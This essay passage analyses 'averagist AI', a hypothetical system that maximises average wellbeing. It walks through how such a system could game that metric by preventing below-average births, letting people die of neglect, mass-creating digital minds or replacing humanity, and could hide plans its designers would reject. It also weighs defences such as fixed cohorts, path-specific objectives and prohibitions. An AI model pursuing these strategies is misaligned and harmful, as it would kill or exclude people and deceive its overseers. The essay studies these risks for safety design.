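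Tarsney and Thomas take this result as evidence that the average view differs less from its rivals in practice than philosophers had assumed, not as a refutation. But the result weakens the main argument for the view. Someone who adopts it to avoid preferring a vast population of barely worthwhile lives may have to prefer one anyway, because so many fish and mice have already lived.

The average view also lets outsiders influence anyone who acts on it. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that people in our galaxy accept the average view while those in the Andromeda galaxy accept the total view. The two galaxies can exchange messages but can't otherwise affect each other. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of simple animals with wellbeing close to zero and send us proof. Nobody here would be better or worse off, but we would have reason to act as though we accepted the total view.

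## An averagist AI that can affect which beings exist

Philosophers who rank populations by average wellbeing can rarely do much about who exists. An AI system with the same ranking as its objective might be able to. An *averagist AI* is a system that maximises average wellbeing or satisfaction over whichever beings exist or use it. The case for worrying about one has four premises:

1. The system maximises an average over whoever exists or uses it.
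2. It can influence births, deaths, copying or access.
3. Changing the membership is sometimes cheaper than improving lives.
4. Nothing else in its objective or constraints rules such changes out.

If all four premises hold and the system is competent enough to notice its opportunities, it will sometimes change who exists without making anyone better off. That inference is hard to dispute, so the argument depends on whether the premises are true.

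### One being or twenty-five

Suppose an AI shares 100 units of resources equally among n beings, and a being with r units has a wellbeing of √r − 1. Each extra unit helps a being less than the one before, and a being with one unit has a wellbeing of zero. Average wellbeing is 10/√n − 1, and total wellbeing is 10√n − n.

| Beings | Units each | Average wellbeing | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
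| 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every additional being lowers average wellbeing, so an averagist AI creates only one being and gives it everything. Total wellbeing peaks at 25 beings, where adding another would reduce the others' wellbeing by about as much as the newcomer gained.

The example leaves out how people benefit each other. If a solitary being had zero wellbeing for lack of company, the averagist AI would create two beings, each with a wellbeing of about 6.1. In the real world, a large population also produces inventions and medicines that raise average wellbeing, but this reason for keeping a large population weakens if AI systems do the inventing.

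### Does any present system fit?

Recommenders and chat assistants fit the first premise loosely, because companies choose between versions partly by average results among active users. These averages measure clicks or messages, which may have little to do with wellbeing.

Developers also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) shows that this method can fall far short of maximising average satisfaction. It fits a single set of preferences to everybody's choices, as if one "mythical" user had made them all.

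Suppose 60% of users get a benefit of 0.2 from answer A and none from answer B, while the other 40% get a benefit of 1 from B and none from A. The average benefit is 0.12 for A and 0.4 for B. People choose more reliably when they care more, but A can still win about 53% of comparisons, so the model learns to give A. The comparisons show which answer people prefer but give too little information about how strongly they prefer it.

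Gölz and colleagues define a method's *distortion* as the best achievable average divided by the average the method achieves, which is 3.3 in this example. They prove that no method can avoid distortion entirely if each user makes only one comparison, though some alternatives to RLHF have much lower worst-case distortion. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) likewise concludes that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons.

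A design by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard comes much closer to the first premise. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014), an AI first learns a model of the world that includes a model of each person. It then asks the simulated people to rate possible futures from 0 to 1 and acts to maximise the average rating. Hibbard averaged over the people alive when the AI starts acting, so that it would gain nothing by creating humans who are easier to please. Anyone who dies is given a rating of zero, because dropping the dead from the average could lead the AI to cause the deaths of people who gave low ratings. The design is theoretical, and Hibbard acknowledges that nobody could compute its equations exactly.

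### Power over membership, and its price

Software already influences who can use a service. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, gives the example of a system that helps allocate doctors' time and laboratory tests, which has to trade off patients' lifespan, quality of life and fertility. Such a system affects births and deaths only marginally, and an AI would need far more power to determine the size of the human population. Copying software is much easier, so if programs can have wellbeing, an AI with enough hardware could greatly change the average without controlling human births.

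*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives several reasons to expect that new digital minds could take fewer resources to satisfy than existing people. A digital mind wouldn't need housing or catch diseases, and it could run thousands of times faster than a human brain, so it could experience many years of life in one calendar year. Human pleasures fade with repetition because they evolved to promote reproduction. Changing this in a living person might require brain surgery or destroy their identity, but a designer could leave the limitation out of a new mind. If wellbeing consists of satisfied preferences, a designer could more easily create a satisfied mind by giving it a simple preference, such as wanting someone to press a particular red button at least once.

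These possibilities matter only if digital minds can have wellbeing. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that there are good reasons to think some present systems have it, but admits that the arguments are inconclusive. An averagist AI that wrongly attributed wellbeing to digital minds would raise its score by creating systems that it counted as happy but that felt no happiness.

However, the third premise doesn't depend on digital minds. The heart clinic needed no resources to refuse a high-risk patient, and preventing a birth may take far fewer resources than improving thousands of lives.

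### Constraints on what the system may do

Current language models don't usually endorse sacrificing people for a better total or average. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most of the models it tested strongly endorse helping everyone impartially and strongly reject *instrumental harm*, meaning harm to some people for the sake of a greater good. But a model's answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence of what it would do with real power over people's lives. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between language models' preferences and their behaviour.

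A strict rule against killing would stop an AI from raising an average by killing people, but it would not stop the AI from raising it by preventing people from existing. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* argues more generally that moral rules are "no royal road to safe AI" and could create dangers of their own.

The argument is therefore a warning about giving a powerful future system an objective like Hibbard's without his precautions. It doesn't apply to any of these systems as they now operate.

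### How an averagist AI could raise its score

Preventing below-average lives could look like ordinary policy. Suppose 1,000 people have an average wellbeing of 5, and ten children who would each have a wellbeing of 3 are about to be conceived. Their births would lower the average to 4.98. An averagist AI would value preventing these births as much as raising everyone else's wellbeing by 0.02. If the AI advised a health ministry, it could recommend contraception in poor districts and fertility treatment in rich ones. Each recommendation might have a respectable justification, and some couples would welcome the contraception.

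An AI that averages only over living people can raise its score by letting someone with below-average wellbeing die of neglect. That person would probably become more miserable before dying, which would lower the average further, so the AI would also have a reason to make the death quick.

If a rule stopped the AI from removing anyone, the AI could still raise the average by adding beings who are above it. Adding 8 billion digital minds at 50 to a world of 8 billion people at 5 raises the average to 27.5, and adding 72 billion raises it to 45.5, even if no human notices any difference. This works with identical copies only if each one counts separately. Shulman and Bostrom note that an exact copy might be a new person or another instance of the original.

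The digital minds would also be at risk. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour deleting obsolete minds and replacing them with more productive ones. An averagist AI that counted only living minds would have a further reason to do this, because replacing older minds with happier ones would raise the average.

### Replacing humanity

Some of these dangers also arise with a summed objective. Suppose the resources that sustain one human at a wellbeing of 5 could instead sustain ten digital minds at 50 each. In a world of 100 humans, replacing one human with ten digital minds raises total wellbeing from 500 to 995 and average wellbeing from 5 to about 9.1. Each further replacement raises both, until there are 1,000 digital minds and no humans.

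AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) makes this objection to total utilitarianism, saying the view could recommend giving all resources to AIs even if humans died out. It sets aside the average view, but averaging would not help here.

The two objectives diverge when supporting humans takes nothing from the digital minds. Suppose the 1,000 minds at 50 already exist, and the leftover resources, which only humans can use, could support 100 people at 5. Creating those people raises the total from 50,000 to 50,500 but lowers the average from 50 to about 45.9, so an averagist AI would leave the resources unused.

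| Change | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Replace humans with more numerous, happier minds | Rises | Rises |
| Prevent good but below-average lives that cost others nothing | Rises | Falls |
| Add miserable beings to a world of even greater misery | Rises | Falls |
| Add many barely happy beings to a flourishing world | Falls | Rises |

The second and third rows show dangers of averaging that a sum avoids. The last row is a danger of the sum.

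*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that Shulman and Bostrom seem to conflate two ways in which digital minds could outweigh humans. Each mind might get more wellbeing from its resources than a human would, or there might be far more digital minds than humans. Adding more digital minds can increase total wellbeing even if each is no happier than a human, but it would not then increase average wellbeing.

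This difference affects a compromise that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, in which humans keep 0.01% of all resources and digital minds get the rest. The resources would be so vast that humans could still be extremely rich, and the total would be about 99.99% as high as if they got nothing. If each human's share could instead support ten digital minds, humans would be only one in 100,000 of the population, so the average would hardly fall either. But if an averagist AI had put everything else into one gigantic mind with a wellbeing of a million, including 8 billion humans with a wellbeing of 5 would bring the average down to about 5. Even where the compromise barely lowers the score, a strict maximiser of the total or the average would reject it, because it could score slightly higher without humans.

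### Whom the average covers

Widening the group whose wellbeing is averaged can reverse an averagist AI's incentives. Suppose the 8 billion people alive have an average wellbeing of 5. Tarsney and Thomas assume that about 100 billion mammals are alive at any time. If these mammals average zero and are the only sentient beings besides people, the average across people and animals is about 0.37. The table shows how the average changes after the early, painless death of a person at 3, the birth of a child at 3, or the creation of a digital mind at 50. Suppose also that the service's users average 5 and that the person who dies is one of them.

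| Who counts | Early death of a person at 3 | Birth of a child at 3 | New digital mind at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present users of a service | Rises | No change | No change |
| All living humans | Rises | Falls | No change |
| All living sentient beings | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| All sentient beings who ever live | Falls | Rises | Rises |

If an AI's objective averages over only its present users, a person who closes their account drops out of the average just as they would if they died. Recommender systems that drive people away have this effect.

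An AI that averages over all living humans has a reason to prevent the child's birth, but one that averages over all living sentient beings has a reason to encourage it, because the child would be much better off than the typical mouse. The second AI also has a reason to let wild animals die out. If it can influence which creatures officially count as sentient, it could instead have the animals reclassified as non-sentient, much as Florida schools relabelled weak pupils.

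Humans would soon lose this advantage if the AI created enough digital minds. With a trillion of them at 50, the average across living beings would be about 45, and the child would again lower it.

When the average includes everyone who ever lives, an early death removes good years from a life but doesn't remove that life from the average. There have also been so many animals that the average barely moves. On Tarsney and Thomas's estimate of past mammals, adding a trillion digital minds with a wellbeing of 50 would raise it by less than 0.0001. The child would therefore still be above average if past animals' wellbeing averaged close to zero.

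### Would a capable AI know what its designers meant?

Someone who asks for higher average wellbeing usually wants people to be better off. A capable AI would surely understand this, just as a hospital manager told to raise the survival rate knows not to turn patients away to achieve it.

But an AI can understand the purpose of an instruction without acting on it. Heart surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania knew that report cards were supposed to improve care, and there is good evidence that some of them avoided high-risk patients anyway. An AI that maximises a literal average could likewise predict that its plans would horrify its designers, and this could give it a reason to hide the plans but no reason to change them.

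The reply is stronger for systems that developers train to follow intentions. If such training works, the system treats a request to raise average wellbeing as evidence of what people want instead of as a formula to maximise. It is then not an averagist AI, so the first premise fails. How reliably developers can train powerful systems this way is a separate question.

Some designers might mean the average literally. They would think a world with fewer below-average lives is better, so an AI that understood them perfectly would still try to prevent such lives.

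Eckersley raises a related problem for systems that learn their objectives from human feedback. If such a system learns a complete ranking of outcomes, that ranking will violate some principles that people find compelling, as every complete ranking does.

### How much one mistake could cost

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in the series *Better Futures* (2025), argues that a future in which everyone is rich, free and content could still lose most of its value through a single moral error. Population ethics is one example. On the total view, a small population with excellent lives might achieve almost none of the value that vast numbers of less happy beings could have. On a critical-level view, the opposite could be true, and a future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings might even be worse than nothing.

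The resource example shows how Moorhouse and MacAskill's point applies to the average view, which they do not discuss in this passage. With a million units instead of 100, an averagist AI would create one being with a wellbeing of 999, while an AI that maximised the total would create 250,000 beings with a wellbeing of 1 each. The averagist AI would achieve only 0.4% of the highest possible total, and the other AI only 0.1% of the highest possible average. If either theory is correct, an AI that follows the other would therefore lose over 99% of the achievable value.

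Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. If there are five factors and each is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected product is only about 0.03. A single factor near zero brings the whole product near zero. The model illustrates how one error could destroy most of the future's value, but it doesn't establish that value is a product of such factors. If the factors added up instead, one failure would remove at most a fifth of the maximum value.

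### Objectives that allow for doubt

Eckersley concludes that high-stakes systems should not have objectives that rank every pair of outcomes with certainty. One reason is the impossibility theorems in population ethics, which apply to objectives based on either total or average welfare.

Combining average and total wellbeing in one objective doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an AI's score is average wellbeing plus one point for every 10 billion units of total wellbeing. With 10 billion people at a wellbeing of 5, the average and the total each contribute 5 points. With a trillion people at a wellbeing of 1, the average contributes 1 point and the total contributes 100, so the average hardly matters. Eckersley calls this the exchange-rate problem and notes that a weighting which seems sensible for today's population could fail once technology allows a much larger population.

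Eckersley's alternative is to build uncertainty into the objective, either by letting the system treat some outcomes as impossible to compare or by giving it probabilities about which is better. Some uncertainty is unavoidable if the system is to respect conflicting principles. Suppose three principles imply that A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Any complete ranking must violate at least one of them, so the probabilities of violating each must add up to at least 1. At least one principle therefore has a one-in-three or greater chance of being violated. In general, a cycle of n principles leaves at least one with a probability of violation of 1/n or more.

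If the system instead leaves comparisons open, it must leave at least two open in any such cycle. With only one open, the others would settle it, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

An uncertain system could ask a human, choose at random among well-supported options, or do nothing, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Doing nothing can also determine who exists, for example when a health system postpones a decision about fertility treatment.

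Eckersley also conjectures that powerful systems that are certain of their open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while systems that are uncertain of their objectives will try to disempower only those who threaten a wide range of objectives. Neither conjecture has been proved. The second is doubtful if the uncertainty covers only the average and total views, because replacing humans with more numerous, happier minds raises both average and total wellbeing. A system unsure which of the two to maximise would still favour the replacement. It would hesitate only if it gave some weight to a view on which happier replacements can't make up for the loss of existing people.

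## Whether the defences work when exclusion means non-existence

A patient the heart clinic refuses still exists, so an evaluator can list that patient beforehand and later check whether they survived. A child who is never conceived has no outcome to check, and nobody could have listed them beforehand. The defences that work against a selective surgeon may therefore fail against an AI that can affect who comes into existence.

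### Deaths prevented by preventing births

Health economists have already encountered this problem. Zionts and Millum (2021), in *How not to count the health benefits of family planning*, examine a plan to expand health services for women and children in 74 poorer countries. The study group behind the plan estimated that it would prevent 147 million child deaths by 2035. Better treatment and prevention of disease would save 69 million of these children. Family planning would avert the other 78 million deaths, mostly because the children would never be born.

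The group counted the children who would have died young but ignored those who would have lived. If contraception prevents 1,000 births in a place where 5% of children die, the group's method counts 50 deaths prevented and gives no weight to the 950 children who would have survived. By the same reasoning, treating infertility does harm, because some of the resulting children will die. Zionts and Millum call the method "functionally antinatalist", meaning that in effect it treats bringing people into existence as bad, though they doubt the group intended this. They object to the calculation, not to contraception, which also prevents mothers' deaths.

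The group's score is a sum of harms, so it falls whenever there are fewer people to suffer them. An average can also improve if the births prevented are mostly high-risk. Evaluators can reduce the problem by starting the count earlier in pregnancy. *Effect of prenatal screening on trends in perinatal mortality*, a Dutch study, warns that mortality figures are likely to be substantially biased if they omit pregnancies terminated after a diagnosis of fetal abnormality. But the count can't start before conception, because there is nobody to include.

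### Fixing the list to people alive now

The simplest fixed cohort for a powerful AI is everyone alive when it starts work, as in Hibbard's design. This removes the reward for adding or removing people, but it gives no weight to people born later. Suppose a policy would raise the wellbeing of 8 billion living people from 5 to 5.1 and leave 20 billion people born later at −10 instead of 5. An AI that counts only the living would adopt it.

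Greaves makes a similar objection to *presentism*, the view that only people who exist now matter. If everyone affected is yet to be born, a presentist can't say that a future of bliss is better than one of torment. Eckersley warns that AI systems that pool the preferences of existing people could lead to a "dictatorship of the present". The danger is smaller if the AI asks living people to rate whole futures, as Hibbard's would, since many of them care about their descendants. But later people would still count only as much as living people cared about them.

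The list could also include later people who will exist whatever the AI does, but large choices leave few such people. This is the *non-identity problem*. *Is the non-identity problem relevant to public health and policy?* describes Parfit's example of a society that can either conserve its resources or use them up. Each policy affects whom people meet and have children with, so after 200 years the two policies would have produced entirely different individuals, none of whom would qualify for the list. Those who live badly because their ancestors used up the resources would never have existed if their ancestors had conserved those resources.

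The average view can deal with this case, because an average doesn't depend on who the people are. If equal numbers of people live under both policies and those under conservation have better lives, conservation has the higher average. But the fixed-cohort defence fails, because it needs the same people to exist under both policies.

Some health economists nevertheless recommend a rule of this kind. Luyten, Verbeke and Schokkaert (2022), in *To be or not to be*, propose counting "necessary" future lives, which will exist whatever a health service decides, and excluding "potential" lives, which depend on its decision. Keller and Chambers (2022), in *Valuing infertility treatment*, apply the rule to fertility clinics. Under it, evaluators count the improvement in a child's health from a screening test during pregnancy, because they take the child's existence as given, but they don't count the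 years of life that infertility treatment creates. Keller and Chambers argue that evaluators would otherwise also have to count the years of life that contraception prevents as a loss.

Keller and Chambers would instead value a birth by what existing people would pay for it. In an Australian survey, the average taxpayer would pay $2.23 a year to raise the chance of a baby from one treatment cycle by one percentage point, which implies $223 per taxpayer for each baby. Other evaluators avoid valuing such lives. *Systematic review of economic evaluations in thalassaemia screening programmes globally*, which covers screening for an inherited blood disorder, notes that studies often report the cost of an intermediate outcome.

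Counting only necessary lives may work for a hospital budget, but it is riskier for a powerful AI, because who counts as necessary depends on what the AI can do. The next table adapts an example from Greaves, with invented names and numbers.

| Option | Ann's wellbeing | Bob's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 50 |
| B | 11 | 1 |
| C | 10 | Never born |

If A and B are the only options, Bob will exist either way, so the AI counts his interests and chooses A. If the AI can also choose C, in which Bob never exists, his existence depends on its choice, so it ignores his interests and chooses B. An AI could therefore stop having to consider someone's interests by gaining the power to prevent their birth.

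### Intention-to-treat without an intended population

A clinical trial can count all participants in the groups they were first assigned to because the researchers have already enrolled them. There is no such enrolment for possible beings, so somebody has to decide which beings the AI was meant to serve, and theories of population ethics differ on whether it is good for more of them to exist.

Suppose an evaluator tries anyway, by listing N possible beings and giving a score of c to each one who never exists. If n of them do exist, with a total wellbeing of T, the average over the list is

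(T + (N − n)c)/N = c + (T − nc)/N.

N and c don't change, so the AI maximises T − nc, the total wellbeing of those who exist minus c for each of them. This is a critical-level view, and Tarsney and Thomas note that the total view is the special case where the critical level is zero. Intention-to-treat over possible beings therefore removes the incentive to raise an average by changing its denominator, but only by replacing the average view with a competing view.

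The evaluator doesn't need to know who is on the list or how long it is, but the choice of c can decide which population scores higher. In the earlier example with twenty possible people, scoring non-existence as zero favoured sixteen people at 25 over four at 50. If non-existence scores 20 instead, the smaller population scores higher, averaging 26 over the list against 24 for the larger one.

Principal stratification measures quality of life only among patients who would survive under either treatment, so researchers do not have to choose a score for the dead. When exclusion means non-existence, the equivalent is to count only the people who would exist under every option, which fails in the same way as the rule about necessary lives.

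### Risk adjustment without comparable cases

Risk adjustment compares each patient's outcome with a prediction based on similar patients. If a person already exists, an evaluator can try to predict how they would fare without the AI. The evaluator can't do this for a being the AI creates, who wouldn't exist otherwise. Keller and Chambers, following the health economist Devlin, point out that conceiving someone can't improve that person's quality of life.

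The prediction would have to come from other beings of the same kind. The AI might have created every member of a new kind of digital mind, so it could make the first few badly and then easily exceed the prediction. Accurate predictions can also give perverse results. Suppose the score is the sum of each being's actual wellbeing minus its predicted wellbeing. If one kind of mind has a predicted wellbeing of −50, creating a million of them at −49 adds a million points, while a child whose predicted and actual wellbeing are both 60 adds nothing.

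Deducting the same amount for every being would remove the reward for creating minds in misery, as long as the amount was not negative. But that amount is again a critical level, so the evaluator has to set it by moral judgement and cannot derive it from data on outcomes.

### Four alternatives

Designers could change the objective, or limit how the AI may pursue it. Each of the main options leaves part of the problem unsolved.

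| Approach | Incentive removed | Incentive left | Moral judgement assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of wellbeing | To prevent good lives because they are below average | To create as many beings with positive wellbeing as possible | Where zero lies, and that creating wellbeing is as good as increasing it for existing people |
| Sum above a critical level | To create vast numbers of lives below that level | To create vast numbers just above it, and to prevent good lives below it | What the critical level is |
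| No credit for membership changes | To change who exists for the sake of the score | None, but side effects remain and some beings go uncounted | Which population would exist by default |
| Prohibitions | To use forbidden methods | To use any permitted method | Which acts are wrong even if they raise the score |

The sum has one considerable theoretical advantage. Greaves observes that every known impossibility theorem in population ethics assumes that the Repugnant Conclusion, or something close to it, is false. None of the theorems therefore rules out a view that accepts that conclusion, as the sum does. But an AI that maximised the sum might actually create a vast population with barely worthwhile lives.

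With a critical level, adding a person raises the score only if their welfare is above a fixed threshold, so creating blissful digital minds would not turn the birth of a moderately happy child into a loss, as it can under an average. But the level is hard to set. If it is 1, ten billion people with welfare of 100 score 990 billion, and ten trillion people at 1.1 score slightly more. If it is 50, adding a hundred people at 49 lowers the score by 100, while adding one person in misery at −49 lowers it by only 99. Greaves presents this as a dilemma, because a low level leads back towards the Repugnant Conclusion and a high one makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse.

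### Giving no credit for gains through membership

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train an AI so that it gains nothing from influencing a chosen part of the world. They call that part *delicate* if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. The designer picks a default action and predicts how the delicate part would develop after it. The training process then scores every other action as if the delicate part had developed the same way.

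In the paper's illustration, a robot wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. With an ordinary objective, the robot pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. With the path-specific objective, the score for the short path assumes that the person is still there, so pushing earns nothing and the robot takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

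The same method could apply to who is in the population. In the earlier example of 1,000 people at 5 and ten expected children at 3, preventing the births raises the average from 4.98 to 5. If the default is that the children are born, a path-specific score still counts them and stays at 4.98 even if the AI prevents the births, so the AI has no reason to prevent them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, but protected only users' preferences. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. The method had no appreciable effect on how users' loyalty changed, and therefore none on who used the site. The researchers deliberately left loyalty unprotected because they thought it acceptable for a service to win loyalty by serving people well. To remove the incentive to shape the population, a designer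 would have to protect loyalty too.

Removing an incentive doesn't remove side effects. Even random recommendations changed users' preferences in the simulation, and an AI that made housing more expensive could reduce births even if its objective didn't reward that. Farquhar and colleagues say the method is safe only if such undirected effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to prove. Experiments also generally can't measure the required effects over several steps, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

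The choice of default causes another problem when it determines membership. If digital minds would not exist by default, the score leaves out their wellbeing even after the AI has created them. This removes the incentive to create minds to raise the score, but it also removes any incentive to look after them. An AI that created a million suffering minds as a by-product of its work would lose no points.

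Later work on preferences suggests that no choice of objective easily solves such problems. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare eight objectives, including one that judges outcomes by the preferences people would have had without the AI. They conclude that each either risks harmful influence or is too cautious. The most cautious objective allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences a person might come to have. In some of their examples, doing nothing is the only policy that meets this condition.

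Another approach is to limit how far ahead the AI looks. *MONA* (2025) proves that agents have no incentive to control anything after the current step if they receive only the immediate reward for each action and an overseer's approval of it. Such agents would not prevent births now to raise a later average, but an overseer who favoured a higher average could still approve of preventing births.

Designers could also limit how much an AI may change who is served. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes similar limits on how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, both in one step and over time. Such a limit would reduce the damage an averagist AI could do, but the AI would still choose whichever permitted changes raised the average most. If it could influence 1% of births, it would start by preventing the births of the children it expected to be least happy.

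### Prohibitions on killing, coercion and mass creation

A designer can also forbid particular methods. In the ice-cream example, a penalty of 11 points for pushing the person would work, because pushing and taking the short path would earn −1. But if the short path were worth 20 points, the robot would earn 9 by pushing and 1 by going the long way. A finite penalty is therefore unreliable for an AI that could gain enormously by changing the population. A strict prohibition avoids this problem if developers can make the AI obey it.

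Prohibitions need much less moral theory than a complete ranking of populations does. Someone who doesn't know whether the average or the total view is correct can still be sure that an AI must not kill people or forcibly sterilise them. A ban on mass creation is more controversial because, on the total view, it could prevent an enormous amount of wellbeing. It also needs a definition of "mass" and a rule for when copies of a program count as separate beings.

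An AI that obeyed all three prohibitions could still lower birth rates through its policy advice. Greaves argues that moral rules don't remove the need to rank populations, because they leave many options open and something has to guide the choice among them. The impossibility theorems also have versions about what people ought to choose, so replacing "better" with "permitted" doesn't avoid them.

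### Protecting people who already exist

The best reply to these difficulties is that the gravest near-term danger is to people who already exist, and the ordinary defences can fully protect them from an incentive to remove them from the count. An evaluator can list everyone alive when the AI starts work, track all their outcomes and count an early death as a loss. In the earlier example, replacing one of 100 humans at 5 with ten digital minds at 50 raised the average to about 9.1. If the average covers only the original 100 humans and counts death as zero, it falls to 4.95.

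An AI could still raise the average over the list by sacrificing one person for several others, so a prohibition on killing is still necessary. The evaluator also has to add newborns to the list without giving the AI a reason to choose who is born. One way is to count only later differences from each newborn's predicted wellbeing, so that a birth doesn't change the expected score.

Greaves describes an argument by the philosopher John Broome against the rule that adding a person always leaves the world exactly as good as before. If that were true of adding a child with a wellbeing of 5 and of adding the same child with a wellbeing of 100, the two outcomes would be equally good, which they plainly aren't. An AI that used the rule would have no reason to prefer the happier life.

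Leaving the decision to parents is a reasonable answer for human births as long as AI systems have only a marginal influence on them. This helps less with digital minds, which may have no parents and which an AI could copy in large numbers within days. A ban on mass creation therefore matters more for them, though it doesn't settle how many such minds ought to exist.
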